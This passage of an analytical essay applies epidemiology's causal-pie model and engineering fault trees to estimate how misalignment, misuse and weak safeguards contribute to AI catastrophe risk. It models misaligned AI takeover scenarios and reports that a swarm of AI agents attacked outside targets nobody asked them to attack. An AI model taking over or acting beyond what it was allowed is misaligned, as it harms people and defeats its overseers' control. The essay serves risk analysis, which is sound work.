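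This rule assigns no share to the people who built the AI or left its safeguards weak. Averaging instead over every order in which the four components could be removed, as Eide and Gefeller do for diseases, gives 35% for capable AI, 27% for weak safeguards, 22% for misalignment and 15% for the malicious group. These shares belong to components, not people, and one party may be responsible for several components. If one company built the AI, failed to align it and neglected the safeguards, its share under the averaging rule would be about 85%. The facts about the 200 catastrophes are the same under all of these rules.

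### Testing some common phrases

In the four-component example, the claim "most of the risk comes from misalignment" is true of the excess fraction and the etiologic fraction, but false of the share of cases labeled misalignment if the mixed cases are labeled misuse. Even when the claim is true, it doesn't mean that other causes matter less. Most of the risk also comes from weak safeguards, whose excess fraction is 76%, and all of it comes from capable AI.

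**"Even if we solve alignment, there could still be a catastrophe."** Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* (2024) makes a similar claim about misuse, which it defines broadly, to include reckless deployment without adequate safeguards. The claim is true whenever misalignment's excess fraction is below 100%. In the four-component example, solving alignment would leave a risk of 8%. The claim shows that solving alignment is not enough, but it would also be true if the remaining risk were 0.01%, so by itself it is a weak argument for working on misuse.

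Misalignment can be the bigger problem even if misuse causes catastrophes sooner. In the 100 futures with dated catastrophes, misuse comes first and produces 60 of the catastrophes, but removing it would avert only 20 of them by 2100, while removing misalignment would avert 40. Someone who mainly wants to prevent a catastrophe before 2036 should still work on misuse, since it produces every catastrophe up to then. Coming first is a good reason to work on misuse first, especially if the same people can turn to misalignment afterwards.

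**"My probability of a catastrophe from misalignment is 12%."** In the four-component example, the total risk is 20%, and eliminating misalignment would remove 12 percentage points of it. But catastrophes involving a misaligned system make up 14.4 points, and in 9.6 of those the system acts without a malicious group. Someone might report any of these numbers as her probability of a catastrophe "from misalignment", and a listener could not tell which quantity she meant.

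She could avoid the problem by saying, "If every AI system built before 2100 were aligned and nothing else changed, I think the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 would fall from 20% to 8%." This is longer, but readers who disagree can see what she is claiming.

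## When more than one sufficient cause is complete

In the four-component example, aligning every AI system would still leave 80 catastrophes in 1,000 futures. In 24 of those 80, the system was originally misaligned, but aligning it would not prevent the catastrophe because a malicious group and weak safeguards were enough to cause one.

Gatto and Campbell quote the philosopher David Lewis's general definition of such cases, from 1986. Two events are redundant causes of a third if all three happen, either of the two would have brought about the third without the other, and the third would not have happened without at least one of them. The usual example is two people throwing rocks at a window. If both rocks hit the glass at the same instant, the breakage is overdetermined. If one rock hits first, it pre-empts the other, as misuse in 2032 pre-empted misalignment in 2038.

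Redundant causes are a problem for defining a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened. If either of two thrown rocks would have broken a window, neither throw counts as a cause by that test. Lewis defended a counterfactual account of causation, but in *Causation as Influence* (Lewis, 2004) he calls it obvious that the simplest version "breaks down in cases of redundant causation". Rothman and Greenland's definition also counts a factor as a cause if the effect would otherwise have occurred *later*, so a rock that arrives first is a cause. If the two rocks arrive together, neither throw meets this definition either.

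The excess fraction applies the same test to many cases at once, so it has the same weakness. Suppose two pies with no slice in common are both complete in every case of a disease. Removing any single slice then prevents no cases, so every slice has an excess fraction of 0% and the fractions sum to 0%. Yet removing one slice from each pie would prevent every case. If only some cases are like this, they lower the sum, but not to 0%.

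### How two pies come to be complete

Some people will complete two pies by chance, and this happens more often when the components are common. Gatto and Campbell also show that it happens more often when the pies share a component. In their example, everyone has an exposure E, and every other component has a prevalence of 40%. The first two rows of the table are theirs, and the others follow from the same prevalences.

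| | No shared component | One shared component |
|---|---|---|
| Pies | (E and U1) or (U2 and U3) | (E and U1) or (U1 and U4) |
| People who complete both pies | 6.4% | 16% |
| People who fall ill | 49.6% | 40% |
| People who would fall ill without E | 16% | 16% |
| Excess fraction of E | 68% | 60% |

Completing both pies requires three components besides E in the left-hand column (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4) but only two in the right-hand column (0.4 × 0.4). As a result, 40% of the sick people on the right have a second complete pie, compared with 13% on the left. Having a second complete pie lowers the excess fraction of E but not that of U1, which is 100% on the right because both pies include it.

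A shared component can also complete both pies at the same moment. Suppose an AI system is misaligned and a malicious group has access to it, but strong safeguards prevent both takeover and misuse. If the company then switches off the safeguards, the takeover pie and the misuse pie become complete together, and the catastrophe is overdetermined. If the safeguards had been weak from the start, one pie would probably have pre-empted the other.

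Two pies that share no slice can also be linked if a slice of one and a slice of the other have a common cause. A race between developers might lead companies both to skimp on alignment and to sell access to customers they have not checked. The pies for takeover and misuse would then tend to be complete in the same futures.

### How redundancy hides a cause

As with the soldiers exposed to radiation, comparing exposed and unexposed people at the end of a study misses any cases that the exposure only brought forward. Gatto and Campbell illustrate this with an invented twelve-year study of liver cancer in 100 people who lack a particular gene and 100 otherwise identical people who have it. In one pie, the missing gene acts together with aflatoxin, a poison from mould on food. The other pie involves hepatitis C and alcohol but not the gene.

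By the end of the study, five people without the gene have cancer, compared with three of their counterparts, so the risk ratio is 1.7. But the missing gene produced three of the five cancers. One of those three people later acquired hepatitis C and drank, so that person's counterpart also developed cancer, from the second pie, before the study ended. Without that redundancy, the risk ratio would have been 5 to 2, or 2.5.

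| Of the three cancers the missing gene produced | Cases among counterparts | Risk ratio | Excess fraction | Etiologic fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None is redundant | 2 | 2.5 | 60% | 60% |
| One is redundant | 3 | 1.7 | 40% | 60% |
| Two are redundant | 4 | 1.25 | 20% | 60% |
| All three are redundant | 5 | 1.0 | 0% | 60% |

Gatto and Campbell work out the middle two rows. The last row extends their example to the extreme case, where the missing gene produces most of the cancers but a perfect study would find no association. The usual remedies don't solve this. Gatto and Campbell point out that even a randomised trial has the problem, and that using disease rates instead of risks still gives 1.7 in their example.

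They also worry about what happens after researchers overlook a redundant cause. Suppose that most people in some country eat aflatoxin as children and meet hepatitis C and alcohol only as adults, so that the aflatoxin pie is usually complete first. Researchers overlook aflatoxin because of the redundancy, discover that alcohol causes liver cancer, and persuade people to drink less. Nearly as many people get cancer as before. A campaign against aflatoxin alone could also disappoint, because many of the people it saved would later complete the alcohol pie. A study that finds no excess effect for a redundant cause therefore misses what produced the disease, though it correctly estimates what removing that cause alone would achieve within the period.

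### The formula for two independent routes

We can calculate how much redundancy to expect when there are two separate routes to catastrophe. Let p be the probability that the first route is complete by 2100 and q the probability that the second is, and suppose that the two are independent and share no component. Then

only the first route complete = p(1 − q)

only the second route complete = q(1 − p)

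both complete = pq

The total risk is the sum of the three, p + q − pq. Closing the first route averts a catastrophe only in futures where the second is incomplete, so

excess fraction of the first route = p(1 − q) / (p + q − pq)

The table gives the result when both routes are equally likely.

| Probability of each route | Total risk | Both complete, as a share of catastrophes | Excess fraction of each route | Sum | Risk after closing one route |
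|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 0.5% | 49.7% | 99.5% | 1% |
| 10% | 19% | 5.3% | 47.4% | 94.7% | 10% |
| 30% | 51% | 17.6% | 41.2% | 82.4% | 30% |
| 50% | 75% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 50% |
| 90% | 99% | 81.8% | 9.1% | 18.2% | 90% |

When both risks are small, the fractions are almost like shares of a fixed total, because the two routes are rarely complete together. As catastrophe becomes more likely, each fraction shrinks. An optimist might give misalignment and misuse a probability of 10% each, and a pessimist might give them 90% each. Both consider the two problems equally serious, but the optimist should expect a complete solution to misalignment to remove almost half of the risk, and the pessimist only about a tenth.

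The pessimist has at least as much reason as the optimist to work on alignment. The risk falls by nine percentage points for both of them, from 19% to 10% for the optimist and from 99% to 90% for the pessimist. The pessimist's chance of survival rises tenfold, from 1% to 10%, which is a far larger proportional gain than the optimist's.

### Unequal risks

In an appendix to *The Precipice*, Ord points out that when risks are combined, a larger risk matters disproportionately more than a smaller one, although the effect is slight when all the risks are small. If two independent risks are 10% and 1%, eliminating the larger lowers the total from 10.9% to 1%, and eliminating the smaller lowers it to 10%. The larger is therefore eleven times as important, though it is only ten times as large. With risks of 90% and 10%, eliminating the larger lowers the total by 81 percentage points and eliminating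 the smaller lowers it by one, so the larger is 81 times as important, though it is only nine times as large.

Positive correlation between the two risks widens the gap. In the extreme case, the 10% risk occurs only in futures where the 90% risk also occurs, so eliminating the 10% risk does not reduce the probability of catastrophe.

*People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) starts from the same fact, that the chance of surviving several independent risks is the product of the chances of surviving each. If humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another, raising the 4% to 9% helps more than raising the 40% to 80%. The first change makes the chance of surviving both 3.6% (9% × 40%), and the second makes it 3.2% (4% × 80%).

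Elga and colleagues then work out how to divide a fixed budget among the risks. They define a risk's "complacency" as the chance of surviving it divided by the amount that a given sum of money would add to that chance. Money should go first to the risk with the lowest complacency. Spending raises that risk's complacency, and once it matches the next lowest, the two should share what is left.

Suppose we have a 10% chance of avoiding a misalignment catastrophe and a 90% chance of avoiding a misuse catastrophe, and that $100 million would add five percentage points to either. Spending it all on misalignment raises the overall chance of survival from 9% to 13.5%. Spending it all on misuse raises it to 9.5%, and an even split raises it to about 11.6%.

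In their first experiment, 783 Americans divided an imaginary $100 million among three disasters, knowing the chance of each and how far money would reduce it. On average, they spread the money more evenly than they should have and gave too little to the disasters that humanity was least likely to survive. They responded better to how much good the money would do against each disaster.

The misalignment example depends heavily on the assumption that the money adds five points to the chance of avoiding either catastrophe. If the chance of avoiding a misalignment catastrophe is low because the problem is very hard, $100 million may add only half a point. The overall chance of avoiding catastrophe would then rise to 9.45%, slightly less than if the money had gone to misuse. Pessimism about alignment is therefore not enough to show that alignment should get the money.

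### The argument that ruin has many routes

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A common argument for such a high risk is that survival requires many things to go right at once. Researchers have to notice every lethal problem in time to solve it. Managers at the leading company have to tell real solutions from fake ones while under pressure to hurry. The company needs a long enough lead to finish the safety work, and it must not leak its methods to less careful rivals. If any one of these failures is enough for ruin, ruin can be likely even when each failure is unlikely.

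*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls a model of this kind disjunctive. The disaster happens if any of several conditions holds, so it is at least as probable as each condition. In Carlsmith's conjunctive model, the disaster needs all the conditions, so it is no more probable than any one of them. In the causal-pie model, each pie is conjunctive and the set of pies is disjunctive. The fractions for Carlsmith's six premises summed to 600%, but having many separate routes lowers the sum.

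If someone puts the risk of ruin at 90% and thinks it comes from ten independent, equally likely routes, they are giving each route a probability of about 21%.

| Routes closed | Remaining risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 87.4% |
| 5 | 68.4% |
| 9 | 20.6% |
| 10 | 0% |

Each route has an excess fraction of only 3%, and the ten fractions sum to 29%. Closing the first route removes 2.6 percentage points of risk, and closing the last removes 20.6. The value of work on any one route therefore depends on what other people do about the rest. If a funder expects others to close the other nine routes, closing the tenth is worth about eight times as much as it would be if nobody else acted.

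This arithmetic depends on the routes being independent, which they probably are not, because a society that handles one of these problems well is more likely to handle the others well. Suppose three things must go right and each has a 50% chance. If they are independent, the probability of ruin is 87.5%, and guaranteeing one of the three lowers it to 75%. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that people turn out to be competent. If they are, each thing goes right with a probability of 90%, and if not, with a probability of 10%. Each still has a 50% chance overall, but the probability of ruin is only 63.5%.

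Correlation between the failures lowers the total risk but makes fixing any one of them less effective. Guaranteeing one of the three things now lowers the risk from 63.5% to 59%, so that failure has an excess fraction of 7%, compared with 14% when the three were independent. The failures cluster in futures where people are incompetent, and in those futures something else usually goes wrong too.

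Pessimists generally accept that the failures are correlated, but reply that recent history gives little reason to expect competence. A more basic problem is that some of the supposed routes may not be sufficient. An excellent technical solution could work even at a badly run company, and a cautious company with a long lead could make up for slow research. Every route also requires AI systems powerful enough to defeat humanity if they try. Some critics doubt that early misaligned systems would be that powerful. If the critics are right, many of the pies lack this component.

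### "Someone else would build it"

AI developers sometimes defend building a dangerous system by saying that a rival would build it if they did not. They are claiming that their own work is redundant, which can be true. If three companies are all certain to build such a system, and any one of the systems would cause a catastrophe, each company's decision to build has an excess fraction of 0%, but stopping all three would avert the catastrophe.

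In practice the argument depends on what the rival would do and whether its system would be more dangerous. Suppose company A's system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, its less careful rival's system has a 20% chance, and the two risks are independent.

| What company A does | What the rival does | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Builds | Gives up | 10% |
| Builds | Builds with a probability of 90% | 26.2% |
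| Holds back | Builds with a probability of 90% | 18% |
| Holds back | Builds with a probability of 40% | 8% |

Company A would like to compare the first row with the third, which assumes that its system keeps the rival out of the market. Building would then lower the risk from 18% to 10%. But a company can rarely count on keeping a rival out. If the rival builds too, company A adds a second route to catastrophe and raises the risk from 18% to 26.2%. By the two-route formula, with p at 10% and q at 18%, company A's decision has an excess fraction of 31%. The decision is therefore far from redundant, even though the rival would very probably have built a system anyway.

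The rival's conduct can also change, as the last row illustrates. The rival may be hurrying mainly because company A is, and each may be telling its staff and its government the same thing about the other. If company A held back and this cut the rival's probability of building to 40%, the risk would be 8%, lower than in any other row. Holding back gives a lower risk than even the first row whenever it brings the rival's probability below one half. But holding back could raise that probability if company A's engineers and customers moved to the rival and helped it build faster. A developer who says "someone else would build it" has usually assumed an answer to the empirical question of whether holding back would slow the rival down or speed it up.

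Responsibility is a separate matter. Suppose the three companies from the earlier example all build their systems, and the systems cause a catastrophe together. Each company can truthfully say that its withdrawal would have changed nothing. If that were an excuse, it would excuse all three, and nobody would be responsible for a catastrophe that would not have happened without them. Philosophers disagree about whether each of two rocks that hit a window together is a cause of the breakage, or whether only the pair is. On either view the throwers broke it. (Courts have their own rules for such cases.)

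Someone who judges actions purely by their results may be unmoved, because if a company's rivals would go ahead regardless, it would save nobody by holding back. Most people, though, would say that a guard who shoots a prisoner has killed him, even if another guard stood ready to do it. Even a company that cares only about results has a reason to offer to stop if its rivals stop too, because the three decisions each have an excess fraction of 0% but a joint fraction of 100%.

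## Removing a component that several catastrophes share

Removing a component that appears in several pies can prevent many catastrophes, even if nobody knows which pie would have been completed first. In the four-component example, a catastrophe requires capable AI (C) and any two of misalignment (M), a malicious group (H) and weak safeguards (W). Removing C breaks all three pies and cuts the risk from 20% to zero. Removing W breaks two of them and cuts the risk to 4.8%, which is the chance that the remaining pie (C, M and H) is complete.

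M and H also appear in two pies each, yet removing either achieves less. The excess fraction depends on how likely the pies *without* the component are:

excess fraction = 1 − (chance that a pie without the component is complete) / (total risk)

| Component | Pie left after removing it | Risk after removing it | Risk after halving its probability | Excess fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | none | 0% | 10% | 100% |
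| W | C, M and H | 4.8% | 12.4% | 76% |
| M | C, W and H | 8% | 14% | 60% |
| H | C, W and M | 12% | 16% | 40% |

Halving a component's probability lowers the risk by exactly half as much as removing it would, because the components are independent. Epidemiologists measure such partial reductions with the potential impact fraction, which *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* applies to smoking. This fraction replaces "risk without the factor" in the usual attributable-fraction formula with the risk at a lower level of exposure. Halving W gives a potential impact fraction of 38%.

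People who disagree about the relative risks of misalignment and misuse may still agree about the importance of a component that both share. In an earlier example, two people put the total risk at 20% but gave misalignment fractions of 60% and 20%. Their fractions for weak safeguards are closer, at 76% and 84%, so they could fund better safeguards together without settling their disagreement.

### Removing two components

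Removing any two of M, H and W leaves no pie complete, so each pair has a joint fraction of 100%. Their separate fractions sum to 136% for W and M, 116% for W and H, and exactly 100% for M and H.

Fixing safeguards first averts 76% of the catastrophes, and solving alignment afterwards averts the other 24%. In the opposite order, alignment averts 60% and safeguards 40%. *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* calls these increments sequential attributable fractions and suggests they are useful when a health service plans to introduce measures one at a time. A funder who is confident that others will fix the safeguards should value a complete solution to misalignment at 4.8 percentage points of risk, not 12.

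The overlap also gives people a choice of which components to remove. A society that cannot solve alignment can still eliminate the risk in this example by dealing with safeguards and malicious groups. It can also lower the risk without eliminating any component. Halving each of the probabilities of M, H and W reduces the risk to 5.6%, almost as low as removing W altogether.

### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

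Engineers who study how nuclear plants fail use a diagram with the same logic, called a fault tree. The failure they want to avoid, the top event, is at the top, and branches run down to the basic events that could lead to it. An AND gate means that everything below it must happen, and an OR gate means that any one thing below it is enough. A cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the top event. *Fussell-Vesely Importance Measure*, part of PTC's software documentation, defines a minimal cut set as one that would no longer be a cut set if any event were removed. A minimal cut set is therefore a sufficient cause, and the four-component example has three of them.

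The *CSA Tutorial* (2026) from EPRI, an American electric power research institute, advises analysts to check their cut sets for anything missing, including single points of failure. A single point of failure is an event that causes the top event by itself, so it is a pie with one slice. The example has no such event. Capable AI is a necessary cause in the example, but it doesn't cause a catastrophe by itself.

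Engineers often rank events by Fussell-Vesely importance, which is the share of the risk that comes through cut sets containing the event:

Fussell-Vesely importance = (chance that a cut set containing the event is complete) / (total risk)

Fussell-Vesely importance differs from the excess fraction, which engineers call the fractional contribution. *Importance Assessment in PSA with Advanced Calculation Approaches* (Bäckström, Krcal and Wang, 2024) explains the difference with a system that fails if any two of three events occur, which is how M, H and W behave once someone has built the AI. When all three occur, Fussell-Vesely importance counts the failure for each event because each belongs to a complete cut set, although removing one event would leave the other two to cause the failure. In the four-component example, M, H and W all occur in 24 of the 200 catastrophes, so Fussell-Vesely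 importance exceeds the excess fraction by 12 percentage points for each of them.

| Component | Excess fraction | Fussell-Vesely importance | Risk if the component were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| W | 76% | 88% | 35.2% |
| M | 60% | 72% | 48% |
| H | 40% | 52% | 52% |

Fussell-Vesely importance is also the upper limit of the etiologic fraction here, because a component can have helped to produce a catastrophe only if some complete pie contained it.

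Bäckström and colleagues write that engineers sometimes use the two names interchangeably. This does little harm when failures are rare. If M, H and W each had a probability of 1%, the two measures would differ by about a third of a percentage point. But people who worry about AI often give these components probabilities of tens of per cent, so the difference matters. Bäckström and colleagues recommend the fractional contribution for setting priorities, because it measures how much risk would disappear if the event could not happen.

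The last column of the table relates to risk achievement worth, which compares the current risk with the risk if a safety feature were certain to fail. In a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Davis, Denning and Saltos distinguish this measure, which shows how important it is to keep a feature reliable, from risk reduction worth, which helps to choose improvements. Ranking the four components by risk achievement worth reverses their order. Removing malicious groups reduces the risk least, because few have access to the AI, but the risk would rise most if their access became certain. That might happen if a company made a dangerous model freely available to everyone.

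According to the NRC's *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, analysts commonly use Fussell-Vesely importance and risk achievement worth to categorise plant equipment. An expert panel makes the final decision because each measure gives a different insight.

### A fault tree for superintelligence

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for one kind of AI catastrophe. People build a "seed AI" that improves itself repeatedly until it is far more intelligent than humans in all respects. It gains enough power to dominate the world and uses that power to cause a global catastrophe. Six conditions must all hold:

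- superintelligence can arise through this kind of self-improvement
- people create a seed AI
- containment fails
- human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail
- the AI does not make its own goals safe
- nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely

As with Carlsmith's six premises, each condition has an excess fraction of 100% for this scenario. The six conditions differ greatly in how much people can do to prevent them. People can decide whether to build a seed AI, but they can't change whether superintelligence is possible.

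Lower down, the tree has many OR gates. The seed AI might be one of several kinds of new design or an emulation of a human brain. Emulation would require scanning a brain, translating the scan into digital form and running the simulation. Blocking any one of these steps would prevent emulation but leave the new designs available. Creating a seed AI is a necessary cause, but preventing it means blocking every route.

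Barrett and Baum consider review boards that would assess the risk of research projects and steer money away from dangerous ones. They link the boards to each route separately, because a board might more easily stop a large dedicated project than an AI that emerges from existing networks. A board might also miss secret projects or have no authority abroad. The same boards could require projects to use containment, so one institution could act on two of the six conditions.

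In two places Barrett and Baum did not know which gate to draw, so they wrote "AND/OR?". One concerns safety measures built into the seed AI and those taken while it improves itself. If either kind of measure is enough to make the goals safe, both must fail for the goals to be unsafe (an AND gate). If both kinds are needed, either failure makes the goals unsafe (an OR gate). Suppose each kind fails with a probability of 50%, independently. With the AND gate, the goals are unsafe 25% of the time, and perfecting one kind of measure lowers that to 0%. With the OR gate, they are unsafe 75% of the time, and perfecting one kind lowers that only to 50%. The excess fraction of each failure is therefore 100% with the AND gate and 33% with the OR gate, although the measures fail equally often in both cases.

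Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities because they thought doing so rigorously would take much more research. Ten years later, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, still describes analyses of catastrophic AI risk as hard to use directly for prioritising mitigations.

### Shared components in AI catastrophes

Highly capable AI is the most widely shared component. It is in the causal pies for takeover, misuse and a gradual handover of decisions to AI. Fixing M, H and W would not stop the handover.

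Access to a model's weights is a component of fewer catastrophes. The weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model behaves, and anyone with a copy can run the model outside its developer's control. Securing them would hinder both a group that wants to steal a model and a misaligned system that might otherwise end up running unsupervised. It would not prevent a catastrophe caused by the developer itself, by a government with lawful access or by a model whose weights are already public. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters to make their weights harder to steal.

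Other shared components lie outside the AI industry. Some companies that make DNA to order check whether a requested sequence comes from a dangerous pathogen and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. These checks can stop an order from a terrorist or from someone acting for a misaligned AI system. Suppose that, in the four-component example, a fifth of the takeovers and half of the misuse catastrophes could not have happened without made-to-order DNA. Perfect screening would then avert about 24% of all catastrophes, even if it prevented none of the mixed cases. Someone who looked only at the shares for misalignment and misuse would not notice this opportunity. Screening could also prevent attacks that don't involve AI, a benefit not counted in any fraction of AI risk.

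### The 2026 proposals to slow down

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. The reasons he gives in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) are that AI is increasingly helping to build its successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposes independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among companies in democratic countries and, eventually, global coordination.

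Every AI catastrophe in the example requires capable AI, so slowing its development affects a component of every pie. However, Amodei does not propose removing that component. He writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. In the four-component example, such a delay would leave C at 80% and lower other components. If misalignment fell from 30% to 10% and weak safeguards from 50% to 30%, the total risk would fall from 20% to 7.8%. If developers learned nothing during the delay, the eventual risk would still be 20%.

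This is also why Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so he doubts that researchers could have learned much from them about aligning dangerous ones.

The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported a slower pace, while the technology investor David Sacks questioned Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes the dangers worse but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race and was preparing to go public. A company's motives don't affect whether capable AI is a component of every pie, but there is good reason to want outside enforcement because they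 do affect whether the company would keep its promise to slow down when rivals were catching up.

In late November Amodei published a second essay and announced that Anthropic would delay the main training run for its next flagship model by at least six weeks. UA.News reports that smaller-scale research continued and that he wanted federal law to require safety measures.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considers this far too little. He argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the United States' lead over China. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international deal. If the talks fail because China is determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. Amodei calls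 a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first.

Their disagreement depends partly on how long it takes to make AI safe and partly on who else can supply the shared component. Suppose the 80% chance that someone builds highly capable AI comes from a 60% chance that American companies do and an independent 50% chance that someone abroad does. Stopping the American companies alone lowers the total risk from 20% to 12.5%, and only stopping both brings it to zero. Stopping the American companies alone could help even less if foreign developers took less care.

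An agreement to stop both would be hard to reach. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the slowdown and that Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks slowing the race could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties.

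### From a large fraction to a policy

An excess fraction of 100% for capable AI doesn't show that restricting it is the best policy, because the fraction doesn't account for the policy's drawbacks or feasibility. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and a ban would forgo that. It is better to compare reductions that people could achieve. Halving the probability of weak safeguards lowers the risk by 7.6 percentage points. To match that, restrictions on development would have to lower the probability that anyone builds capable AI from 80% to about 50%. Someone who thinks a treaty could do this with acceptable drawbacks should favour the treaty, but someone who expects it to lower the probability only to 75% should probably start with the safeguards.

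#### Components that move together

The figures for W assumed that weak safeguards and misalignment are independent, but a careless company is likely to have both. Suppose the AI is misaligned with a probability of 45% where safeguards are weak and 15% where they are strong, which keeps the overall probability at 30%. The total risk is then 23.6%, and the risk in futures with strong safeguards is 2.4%. If carelessness causes both problems, fixing safeguards everywhere would lower the total risk only to 4.8%, because better safeguards would not make anyone's AI better aligned. The true excess fraction is therefore 80%, rather than the 90% implied by the risk in futures with strong safeguards.

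According to Bäckström and colleagues, engineers who set one event's probability to zero recalculate the events that depend on it but leave unchanged whatever it depends on. The same rule works for AI, provided that the analyst knows which events depend on which.

People may also respond to a safeguard by taking less care elsewhere. In the original example, suppose developers halve the probability of weak safeguards and then feel safe enough to neglect alignment, so the probability of misalignment doubles to 60%. The total risk rises from 20% to 20.8%.

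#### Substitution

An adversary who can't use one route may try another. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that blocking an essential step lowers the risk from its own pathway, but they would examine alternative routes before making any claim about the total risk. If better security kept every malicious group from stealing a model, but half of them obtained a comparable one some other way, the probability of H would fall only from 20% to 10%. The total risk would then fall to 16%, instead of the 12% it would reach if none of them obtained one.

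Public health offers some evidence on how fully people substitute one method for another. *Suicide prevention through means restriction* examined suicide rates in Sri Lanka after the government banned several highly toxic pesticides. Deaths by other methods rose, but much less than pesticide deaths fell, and suicides overall declined by 21% over five years. So blocking one route can help even when others remain open. The result may not carry over to AI, however. Many suicidal crises pass quickly, while an organised group can spend years looking for another way, and a capable misaligned system might find alternatives faster than people could close them.

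If a cause is truly necessary, every causal pie includes it, so no other component can replace it once it is removed. This is a reason to define the target broadly, as "access to any sufficiently dangerous model" rather than "access to this company's model". But a broad target is usually much harder to remove, because every supplier has to cooperate.

#### Safeguards that fail together

Relying on a shared defence also creates a shared weakness. Suppose three safeguards each fail 10% of the time and any one of them would stop a catastrophe. If their failures are independent, all three fail together once in a thousand times. If there is also a 2% chance of a flaw that disables all three, perhaps because they run on the same software, the chance that all three fail rises to about 2.1%. The excess fraction for the common flaw is then 95%.

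Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Bäckström and colleagues describe the standard treatment, which is to add the simultaneous failure to the fault tree as a separate event. The excess fraction of that event shows how much the defenders would gain by making the safeguards less alike. In this example, removing the flaw would lower the chance of total failure from 2.10% to 0.1%. Leaving the flaw in place and improving one safeguard so that it fails 1% of the time instead of 10% would lower it only to 2.01%.

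## Limits of the model: chance, degree and change over time

In the causal-pie model, a catastrophe is certain once every slice of a pie is in place, each slice is either present or absent, and the list of pies never changes. Epidemiologists have argued over these simplifications because diseases do not always fit them. AI catastrophes fit them less well, though some of the results about attributable fractions still hold.

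### Pies that only make a catastrophe likely

A misaligned system behind weak safeguards might never attempt a takeover, or it might attempt one and fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* gives two reasons why causes are not always followed by their effects. The first is that the circumstances may differ in some way, which Rothman's pies allow for by including U, the unknown component causes. The second is that nothing may determine the outcome in advance. In that case the outcome has no sufficient condition, so strictly speaking the causal-pie model does not apply to it.

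VanderWeele and Robins (2012), in *Stochastic Counterfactuals and Stochastic Sufficient Causes*, keep the pies and add chance to them. In their framework the same person under the same exposures may fall ill or stay well, each with some probability. As Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, explains, they attach to each sufficient cause a random variable R, which settles whether that cause really is sufficient on a given occasion. For the takeover and misuse pies of the four-component example, this gives

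catastrophe = (C and W and M and R1) or (C and W and H and R2)

R1 is true if a complete takeover pie goes on to produce a catastrophe, and R2 does the same for misuse.

A determinist can reply that R only stands for slices nobody has found yet. Olsen's *What characterises a useful concept of causation in epidemiology?* defends this view on practical grounds. When a car fails to start, we assume something is missing, such as fuel or a working battery, and look for it. A researcher who accepts probability as the final answer has no such reason to look. Olsen thinks the search is worthwhile even if researchers never find a complete set of causes. Likewise, if a misaligned AI system had every opportunity to do harm and did none, engineers should try to find out what stopped it before attributing the outcome to chance.

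Olsen's advice doesn't show that the missing slices exist. The computer scientist Judea Pearl holds that any probabilistic causal model can be made deterministic by adding enough unobserved variables. The statistician Philip Dawid objects that many of these variables correspond to nothing real. Beckers sides with Dawid, arguing that even some simple cases have no realistic deterministic version. He also thinks a complete list of causes may be available for computer programs, including AI systems, because people built them. Even a complete list can leave room for chance, since developers usually let a language model pick each word at random from several likely ones.

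The risk calculation is the same whether R stands for chance or for ignorance. Suppose the takeover and misuse pies are both complete in each of 1,000 futures, and each pie independently produces a catastrophe with probability 0.5.

| What happens | Futures |
|---|---|
| Both pies would produce a catastrophe | 250 |
| Only the takeover pie would | 250 |
| Only the misuse pie would | 250 |
| Neither would | 250 |

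The risk is 75%. Aligning the AI breaks the takeover pie and leaves a risk of 50%, so

excess fraction of misalignment = (75% − 50%) / 75% = 33%

The malicious group also has an excess fraction of 33%. In the deterministic model both fractions would be 0%, because the other pie would always cause the catastrophe. The fractions rise as the pies become less reliable, because the remaining pie is less likely to cause the catastrophe on its own. Each fraction would be 9% if each complete pie produced a catastrophe 90% of the time, and 47% if each did so 10% of the time.

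In the full four-component example, only 24 of the 200 catastrophes had more than one complete pie, so chance changes the attributable fractions less. If each of the three pies, once complete, causes a catastrophe half the time, the total risk falls from 20% to 10.9%. The attributable fraction rises from 76% to 78% for weak safeguards, from 60% to 63% for misalignment, and from 40% to 45% for a malicious group, while capable AI stays at 100%.

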